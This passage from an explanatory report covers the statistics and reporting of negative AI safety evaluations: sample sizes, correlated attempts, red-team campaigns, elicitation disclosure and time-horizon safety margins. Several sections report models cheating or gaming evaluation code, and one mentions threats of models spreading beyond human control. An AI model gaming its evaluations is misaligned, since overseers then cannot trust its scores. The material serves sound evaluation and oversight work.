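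Which row a decision needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last row. Running the 915 prompts required at a rate of 1 percent is practical, but running the 92,097 required at 0.01 percent probably isn't. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, so for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, no clean result can even halve the odds. For those harms, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, since its true rate is largely unmeasured.

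Kaur compares eight widely used test suites with these requirements. At a harm rate of 1 percent, all but XSTest, which has 250 prompts, are large enough for the third row. None is large enough at 0.1 percent. A model with that lower rate would complete AdvBench without a harmful reply 59 percent of the time, and the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73 percent of the time.

The suites do worse at comparing two models. Kaur calculates their power to detect the difference between a harm rate of 1 percent and one of 0.5 percent. It ranges from 15 percent for XSTest to 59 percent for SafetyBench, which has 2,100 questions, and is 23 percent for AdvBench. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer therefore needs a much larger test to report "half as many harmful replies as our last model" than to bound a single model's rate.

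Kaur's audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the harm rates. Two of the eight suites do not measure harmful replies. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges this and defends the comparison by arguing that people cite all eight to support the same kind of deployment claim. These details do not change the broad result that the suites are big enough for harms at a rate of 1 percent and far too small for harms at 0.01 percent.

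### When fifty attempts count for fewer

All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the fifty failures came from ten attempts at each of five simulated networks. If the model cannot exploit the particular weakness in one network, all ten attempts there will fail, and the last nine add little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

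design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of attempts per network and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same network. ρ is 0 if those attempts are no more alike than attempts at different networks, and 1 if they always turn out the same way. The effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by the design effect. For example, *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers, 20 to each of 120 prompts, with a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so the answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

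For the five networks, the correction does this to the bound:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective attempts | Bound from effective attempts | Bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 26 | 11% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 14 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 | 28% | 19% |
| 0.77 | 7.9 | 6 | 38% | 31% |

The last column comes from a model in which each network has its own success rate. Kaur recommends this kind of model and treats the effective sample size as a rough guide, because the formula for the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. The rough guide is too pessimistic in this example, but by both methods the reported 6 percent could easily be 20.

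An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every attempt had the same outcome. The value has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a stronger model's results on the same tasks. As a rough guide, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the level of difficulty, for two models run up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. With ten attempts per task, that is the range from the third row of the table to the last.

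So adding tasks is usually better than adding attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues consider 400 runs in which differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as luck does. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that in ordinary question sets, several answers to one question are not independent draws, and neither are several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this tripled the standard error. *GYROval* (2026) calls the mistake of treating such results as independent "pseudoreplication", a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, and notes that the standard corrections become unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups, which makes five networks far too few.

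Repeated attempts at one task are the right way to test a claim about that task alone. Fifty failures on one network bound the model's success rate on that network, which is what matters if the concern is a persistent user with a single target. It is a mistake to report them as fifty tests of company networks in general.

A report's wording can also introduce the wrong unit. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95 percent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.3 to 3.1 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers of the card therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive.

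Adaptive testing reduces the number of independent trials even further. A skilled tester reads each reply before writing the next prompt, so the prompts are not independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and a second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. Five failed campaigns of 100 prompts each are therefore five trials, which puts the upper bound on a campaign's success rate at 45 percent. Treating the 500 prompts as separate trials would give a bound of 0.6 percent. Kaur calls counting prompts this way the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

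A good campaign can nevertheless be as informative as thousands of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the campaign's chances of success against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90 and 10 percent, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. A fixed set of prompts comparing rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 prompts to match that. If the chances are 90 and 85 percent, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by slightly less than that, because the testers usually succeed against both kinds of model. A high attack success rate therefore makes a red team's failure informative only if acceptable models usually withstand the same attack. These percentages are illustrative. Estimating the figure for unsafe models requires a positive control, and the figure for acceptable models is particularly hard to estimate.

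### When the test tasks are unlike real use

More attempts do not help if the test uses the wrong tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score on a standard test set predicts performance on other questions from that set, but real-world tasks are not drawn from one. In Kaur's formal version, a clean result on the test prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in use unless something links those prompts to the ones users send. A model might respond harmfully only to a kind of request that the test almost never includes but users often make.

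Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The choice of queries limits this evidence, because they came from ordinary users and the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur concedes that the suites could be close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

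Statistical models can extend a result slightly beyond the questions tested. The US standards agency NIST recommends mixed models that estimate each question's difficulty along with the AI model's ability. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, offers a Bayesian framework for the same sort of nested data. Both approaches treat the test questions as a sample from a wider population, so they help account for the uncertainty from having only five networks. They cannot establish whether real company networks belong to that population.

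### What Kaur asks evaluators to publish

Kaur turns these points into a reporting template with 22 fields, to be completed for each category of harm before a clean result enters a safety case. They cover:

- **What happened:** the category of harm and the threat behind it, the elicitation procedure, the unit that counts as one trial, the number of trials, the number of harmful results, and the number of responses per prompt.
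- **Dependence:** the correlation within groups, the effective sample size, and upper bounds with and without an adjustment for grouping.
- **Sensitivity:** the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, fixed in advance, and its power to detect it.
- **Weight of evidence:** the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, how well the procedure tells the two apart, the resulting likelihood ratio, the ratio the decision requires, and the strongest claim on the ladder that the test supports.
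- **Reach:** how close the test prompts are to real use, whether results hold when testers rephrase a request or use unfamiliar attacks, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test.

Evaluators already have the counts that the template asks for. Kaur says they have the rest of the information too, but that is doubtful. As the five networks showed, the correlation between attempts can't be estimated from a run in which every attempt has the same outcome, and few evaluators will have measured how often their procedure succeeds against an acceptable model. Still, reporting the counts alone would be an improvement. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and no information on dependence.

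### When the outcome is success at a hard task

Kaur's events are harmful replies, and a low rate of those often means that the model refuses. Several of the conclusions change when the event is breaking into a network instead.

The rate that matters depends on how the model is used. A harmful reply to one request in 100,000 can be a problem for a product that answers many millions, which is why Kaur's columns run down to 0.001 percent. If each attempt at a hard task takes hours and costs money, a user might give up long before the hundredth, so a bound of 1 or 5 percent may be enough for the decision. A few hundred attempts would establish that bound, but the evaluator's attempts also take hours and cost money, and she may be able to afford only a few dozen.

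A model that can't break into a network will almost never guess the contents of a payroll file stored on it, so lucky passes matter little. The likelihood ratio after *n* independent failures then reduces to (1 − *d*)ⁿ, where *d* is the probability that a capable model passes a single attempt. If *d* is 50 percent, five failures cut the odds that the model is capable by a factor of 32. If poor tools reduce *d* to 2 percent, five failures cut those odds by only about a tenth.

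Success at hard tasks also tends to cluster by task, and the clustering changes as models improve. On GAIA's hardest level, Mustahsan and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o answered correctly 6.6 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.30, so most of the variation came from luck and repeated runs were informative. GPT-5 answered correctly 44 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.63, so its success depended more on the question. An evaluator who borrows a correlation from a stronger model may therefore overstate how much her weaker model's failures cluster, which errs on the safe side by making her bound too high.

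A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. If a task has ten steps and the model has an independent 60 percent chance of completing each one, it will complete all ten only about 0.6 percent of the time, and fifty attempts will probably all fail. At 80 percent per step, it would succeed about 11 percent of the time. A model that fails all fifty attempts at 60 percent per step would be reported as 0 out of 50, the same as a model that never gets past the first step. Logging how many steps each attempt completed would distinguish the two.

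## What must a report say about how hard the evaluators tried?

The upper bound from fifty failures holds only for the prompt, tools and time limit that the evaluator used. A reader who doesn't know what these were can't judge whether a determined user would do better. How the evaluator chose them also matters. Fifty failures are weak evidence that the model can't do the task if she took the first prompt that ran without crashing, but much stronger evidence if three specialists spent six weeks looking for a better set-up and found none.

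### Ten things to disclose

1. The exact model version and the date of the test. Developers often test an early snapshot, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that such snapshots are often less capable than the released model. The company running the model also matters. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group formed by nine countries and the EU, two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The date tells readers which elicitation methods were available.

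2. Whether the evaluators removed refusals, and how. Readers need to know which safeguards were on and how many tasks the model declined. Removing safeguards can itself lower performance. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, so it is worth testing both.

3. The reasoning setting. Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. More reasoning generally helps, by an amount that varies between fields, so a failure on the lowest setting is weak evidence about the highest.

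4. The tools and the scaffold. For a well-known open-source scaffold the name is enough, but readers can't look up one that the evaluators built themselves.

5. The token budget and the number of attempts per task. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A simulated network called The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI (the AI Security Institute) found that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The scoring rule belongs here too, because "solved in at least one of ten attempts" is a much easier standard than "solved on average".

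6. Any fine-tuning, with the data and the method. The words "custom fine-tuning" alone could describe an afternoon's work or a month's.

7. The hours and skill of the testers. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so a report should give all three for the testers who stand in for them.

8. The level of access. METR labels its published evaluations "Partnership" (GPT-4.5, for example) or "No company involvement" (DeepSeek-R1). That is useful for judging independence, but it does not settle what the testers could do. Testers could fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 without the company's help, because its weights are public. A report should therefore list the permissions themselves.

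9. What the evaluators tried without success. The International Network advises them to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings they later discarded. Otherwise a reader who thinks of an obvious improvement can't tell whether someone has already tested it.

10. Why they stopped. If the last several ideas made no difference, there may be little left to find. If the release date arrived while scores were still rising, there probably was more.

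A report can give most of this information in a sentence or two. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, reported that it tested "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" of an OpenAI model, ran a virology test at least ten times and saw no refusals. The model outscored every human specialist who had taken the test. Readers would have needed these details even more if it had scored badly.

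### When to stop: METR's 2024 guidelines

Elicitation has no natural end, because evaluators can always try another prompt. In 2024, METR proposed a rule for when to stop, with GPT-4 as its example of a reference model. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Under the guidelines, evaluators divide their tasks into a development set, on which they can experiment freely, and a test set, which produces the reported score. They then sort the model's failures into three kinds:

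- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. For example, the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix that could do damage elsewhere. A model might check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks.

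Evaluators correct spurious failures, even those that first appear in the test set, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They try to fix real failures on the development set but count any that remain in the test set as failures. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. Evaluators are finished when no spurious failures remain on the development set and they have addressed every other major type of failure. They may also stop after addressing the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

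METR then asks the evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why. Poor results on easy tasks suggest bad elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators fitted their set-up too closely to the development set. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

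The word "real" is too strong, however, because METR's category includes failures caused by a scaffold that would take a lot of work to improve. If the model in the break-in test keeps losing track of which machines it has searched, that would probably count as a real failure, even though a better memory tool might fix it. "We found no fix in 40 hours" would be more accurate.

Separating the two sets of tasks also weakens negative findings, because fewer tasks are left for the final evaluation. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. With fifty tasks, that leaves ten to fifteen. If the model attempts each of these once and fails them all, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 26 percent for ten tasks and 18 percent for fifteen, compared with 5.8 percent for all fifty. The network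 adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with few tasks might tune on fewer of them. Evaluators should also report failures on the tuning tasks. Tuning usually inflates scores on those tasks, so if the model still fails them, the results if anything overstate its ability.

### The UK institute's checklist

The AI Security Institute wrote its checklist for its own researchers, who establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They fix glaring failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. The institute says elicitation is partly a craft, and it treats its more intuitive advice as provisional.

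The institute's researchers report negative results to one another in a shared format, partly so that nobody repeats an approach that has already failed. This is good practice. If the institute published these records alongside its negative findings, outsiders could use them to judge those findings.

The International Network, to which Britain belongs, has since recommended similar record-keeping to independent evaluators. Its guidance is mainly for automatically graded question sets and does not cover how to interpret results. The Network says many of the practices also suit agents, which are models that act over many steps, as in the break-in test, but it leaves the problems specific to agents to other documents.

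### STREAM: which score would have shown the opposite?

The STREAM standard has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in a developer's model report or system card. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the whole of it. These six criteria bear most directly on negative findings:

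| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score, 1(ii) | State whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Give the score ranges that would show either, the reasons for them, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test |
| Version, 3(i) | Identify the versions tested, their safeguards, and whether any matches the released model | If none matches, estimate the difference in capability |
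| Safeguards, 3(ii) | List the active safeguards and state whether testers tried to get around them | Describe how hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation, 3(iii) | Describe the prompting, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | Add the fine-tuning data, how the testers designed the prompts, resource limits and sampling settings |
| Other conditions, 4(iii) | Give results under important variations, or state that there were none | Give summary statistics for each, or explain why there were none |
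| Falsification, 6(ii) | State what results could have changed the conclusion | State whether the evaluators registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the first row with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. The evaluators say in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would lead to more testing. So an easy test can help rule out an ability, even though it could never establish one, provided that the elicitation was good enough for the low score to reflect what the model can do.

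Fixing the ranges in advance matters because an evaluator who sees a score of 63 percent might otherwise decide that the real cut-off was 70. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which offers another reporting checklist, includes registration even earlier, before the developers build the evaluation.

STREAM grades only the reporting. Under a literal reading, a developer could get full credit on the first and last rows by admitting that it chose its ranges afterwards and registered nothing. That admission still helps readers, who can then discount the result. If details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body that vouches for them.

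The STREAM standard is less demanding about effort. One of its sample texts describes six researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks, but its criteria mention time spent only for attempts to get around safeguards, and none covers why the work stopped. Evaluators who follow STREAM should also report how much time they spent on elicitation and why they stopped.

### VERSIO-AI: a checklist for academic papers

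Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI for academic papers that test language models. Version 1.2 has 13 items:

1. The exact model version, as the provider names it
2. The provider and the method of access
3. The dates of access or testing
4. The model's place in its family (a "mini" version, for instance) and why the authors chose it
5. Whether the claim is about the most capable models, models in ordinary use or one tier, consistent with the model tested
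6. What the authors compared the model with, if anything, and which version of it
7. Whether reasoning was on, if the model has such a mode
8. The amount of reasoning allowed
9. Tools and retrieval of outside documents
10. The scaffold and any structure of repeated turns
11. The prompting strategy
12. The sampling settings and the number of runs per question
13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence, with caveats suited to a positive or negative result

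Gringras and Salahshoor call items 1, 5 and 7 the "Core 3" and propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of them that apply. They estimate that meeting all three takes about two sentences. In a separate specification, they make items 1 and 3 the grounds for rejection, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Under either rule, a paper could pass without stating whether the model had a command line, even though that could easily decide the outcome of a hacking test.

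Medicine has several guidelines for reporting research on AI. CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials and SPIRIT-AI their protocols, while TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM cover prediction models. DECIDE-AI is for early evaluations of systems that support clinical decisions, and STARD-AI is for diagnostic accuracy. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers test an existing language model on a task, with no randomised trial or prediction model. VERSIO-AI is meant to cover those studies, and to supplement the medical guidelines with details of how researchers set up the model.

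The checklist covers what researchers tested better than how hard they tried. It has no item for refusals, the testers' hours and skill, or failed approaches. An author who used one careless prompt could satisfy item 11 by describing that prompt accurately.

### Do reports meet these standards?

The limited evidence is mostly discouraging. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included full elicitation details and concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusions. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11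 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results are a baseline and cannot show whether developers now follow it. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. But they chose these companies for their relatively detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. Academic papers are no better at disclosing settings. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers in the audit behind VERSIO-AI disclosed every setting that applied.

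Whether a newer model appears to have improved can depend on which version of a test the evaluators use. In an example from Reed and colleagues, OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 tied at 59 percent on a virology test, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out all the correct answers. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35.

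### Plotting score against budget

Evaluators can show some of their effort by testing a model at several token budgets and plotting its score at each one. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* did this for seven models on two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack on a company. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, and the researchers saw no plateau.

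Suppose the break-in in the invented test has ten steps. The model completes four on average with 1 million tokens and six with 10 million. On a logarithmic scale that is a straight line:

steps completed = 4 + 2 × log₁₀(tokens / 1 million)

An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens could truthfully write that the model never reached the payroll file. Her plot would show that the model was still gaining two steps with every tenfold increase in tokens, a rate that would take it to all ten steps at a billion. The trend might not continue, but readers could see from the curve that the budget was holding the model back. A curve that levelled off at six steps would be much better evidence of a limit, at least with that scaffold.

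The vertical axis should show partial progress where possible. If it shows only complete successes, the curve can stay at zero until the budget is large enough to complete the task, as it would have for The Last Ones below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for a claim about danger.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models solved about 8 percent of the institute's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks required 50 million.

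If evaluators can test at only one token budget, they should print it beside the result. AISI does this in a chart of the length of cyber task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The caption gives the budget, 2.5 million tokens, and the length of the longest task, 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time even on the longest tasks, so readers can see that the tasks were too easy to give a useful upper bound for either model.

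The same kind of plot can show the best score so far against hours of elicitation. If the score stopped rising after 40 hours and the team continued for another 100, readers can see why the team stopped. A flat line still reflects only the ideas that this team had. Project Naptime's large gains with GPT-4 Turbo came from a new scaffold, and more hours adjusting the old set-up might never have produced them.

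## How much room should a claim leave for later improvements?

Suppose the evaluator in the invented test discloses all of this, and the model still never reaches the payroll file. Her result describes the model on the day she tested it, but the developer will probably rely on it for months. The safety margin, which is the gap between a measured result and a threshold, has to be large enough for the claim to stay true over that time.

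How much room a claim needs depends on what it covers. A claim about one named model needs room for the possibility that the evaluator elicited the model badly, and for better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that users may find while the model is in use. A claim about what the developer's systems can do over the next six months also needs room for a stronger successor, which the developer may train and start using internally before anyone runs the test again.

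### Time horizon as a scale

A margin for later improvements has to be measured on a scale where progress is fairly steady. For software work that models do on their own, METR uses the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would take. The paper estimates a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

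METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*.

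The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less. A model's chance of success on an individual task at the horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

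A model can also succeed at tasks longer than its time horizon. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50 percent success and about 30 minutes for 80 percent. A curve through those two points still gives it a 16 percent chance on a 20-hour task. That figure is rough because a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately, as METR (2026) points out. So "the horizon is below 20 hours" means that the model fails 20-hour tasks more often than not. A success rate well below 50 percent may be enough for a user who can retry.

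Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A tenfold margin above a 3-minute horizon therefore gives much less protection against later improvements than a tenfold margin above a 30-minute horizon.

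### Estimating each part of the margin

To estimate how much poor elicitation might matter, an evaluator can change the set-up and the scoring and see how far the result moves. METR did this in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Change | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven tasks that looked faulty | 3 h 28 min |
| Count runs in which the model cheated as successes | about 3 h 50 min |
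| Make both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's own Codex scaffold | under 1 h |

METR also gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The most generous treatment roughly doubled the standard figure. It was probably too generous, because METR regarded the cheating as unambiguous and looked for faulty tasks only among the failures, so leaving those tasks out could only raise the figure. But these checks cover only the changes METR thought of, and a second team might find others.

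Gains from later techniques are harder to estimate. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. If a new scaffold raises a score from 40 to 50 percent, and training with eight times the compute would have done the same, the gain is eight. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above five, and some above twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

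Those figures describe models several generations old. An evaluator can get a more current figure by rerunning a model she tested a year ago with today's best scaffold and prompts. The improvement over its old score is a rough estimate of what a year of new techniques might do for the model she is testing now. The estimate can miss sudden jumps, such as when Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 percent to 71 percent.

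For successors, the usual method is to extend a trend. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time it takes to grow from a measured value *h* to a threshold *T* is:

months = *D* × log₂(*T*/*h*)

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter in 2024. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a 20-hour threshold, the formula gives:

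| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (best estimate) | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5 h 50 min (top of the 95% interval) | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The same measurement could therefore support a claim for well over a year or for barely three months. The growth rate is the more certain of the two inputs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

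Estimating a factor for each part of the margin and multiplying all three counts some gains twice, because each new model in the trend already benefits from better scaffolds and fine-tuning. If the margin is meant to support a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, this overestimate errs on the safe side.

### METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report is a good example of a margin worked out in public. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, become able to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive and spread without human control. It started from the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and then:

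1. It resampled its data many times with a hierarchical bootstrap, a method that draws random samples, with repeats, at several levels of the data. Each resample gave a plausible horizon for the model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. It extended each growth rate forward as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had been using something equally capable internally before the release.
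3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one resample in forty exceeded.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. The projection had to allow for about seven months of growth, including the 60 days. By simple arithmetic, the best estimate would reach 5 hours 24 minutes in that time if horizons doubled every seven months and about 9 hours if they doubled every four. The top of the interval would reach 11 hours 40 minutes at the slower rate and nearly 20 hours at the faster one. METR's figure is below 20 hours because few resamples combine a high starting point with fast growth.

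METR then rounded up to 20 hours. It believed that most ways of extending the trend would stay below that figure, and judged that even 20 hours was too little for either danger. It based this judgment on more than the benchmark. For example, agents that did well on hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine. And to speed up research tenfold, people would have to stop checking most of the code, because reviewing code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it.

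The margin covers sampling error and growth, but not the choice of scoring method. If METR had started from its most generous figure, 5 hours 15 minutes, the same fivefold allowance would have given 26 hours. METR had good reasons to reject that figure, but a reader should know that the conclusion depends on rejecting it.

The projection also assumes that the trend does not break. METR said it could not rule out a break, such as after an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. It also said it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. It relied on assurances from OpenAI for some of its other assumptions.

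METR's report on GPT-5 covered "further incremental development", which it defined as an improvement no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. This claim is circular, because it supports a conclusion of safety only if the models don't improve too much. METR now prefers to define the covered period by calendar time or compute, which people can observe without knowing how capable the next model is.

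### How the projection fared

The closest check on the April figure is GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public chart on 10 April 2026. Its horizon was about 5.7 hours, or about 13 hours if runs in which it gamed the test counted as successes, according to Smith in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written news article. Both figures are below 13 hours 25 minutes, but the higher one is only slightly below.

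Two months after the projection ended, the measure had become almost unusable for OpenAI's models. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if those runs were discarded. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The standard figure of 11.3 hours is consistent with the 20-hour bound, but its interval extends to 40 hours.

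In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and her guess felt much too conservative to her. The guess may have been better than she thought, since Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours, though on new and harder tasks.

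Opus 4.6 shows the danger of reading a bound on one company's models as a bound on the field, but it doesn't strictly test the projection, because METR had estimated growth rates from OpenAI's models alone. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, is even less useful as a check. When METR added an early version to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so it could not have used them to determine reliably whether any model had passed 20 hours.

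The tasks had also changed since the projection. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth, and noted that other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35 percent. A later score may therefore differ from the projection because the measurement changed. The best check would be to run the old and new models on the same tasks with the same scoring and compare the growth between them with the growth METR had allowed for.

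There is also some evidence that the trend broke, at least at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which found that the company's models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily weigh the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If the estimate is right, a margin designed to last six months at the old rate would have lasted about three.

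### Margins and retesting in safety frameworks
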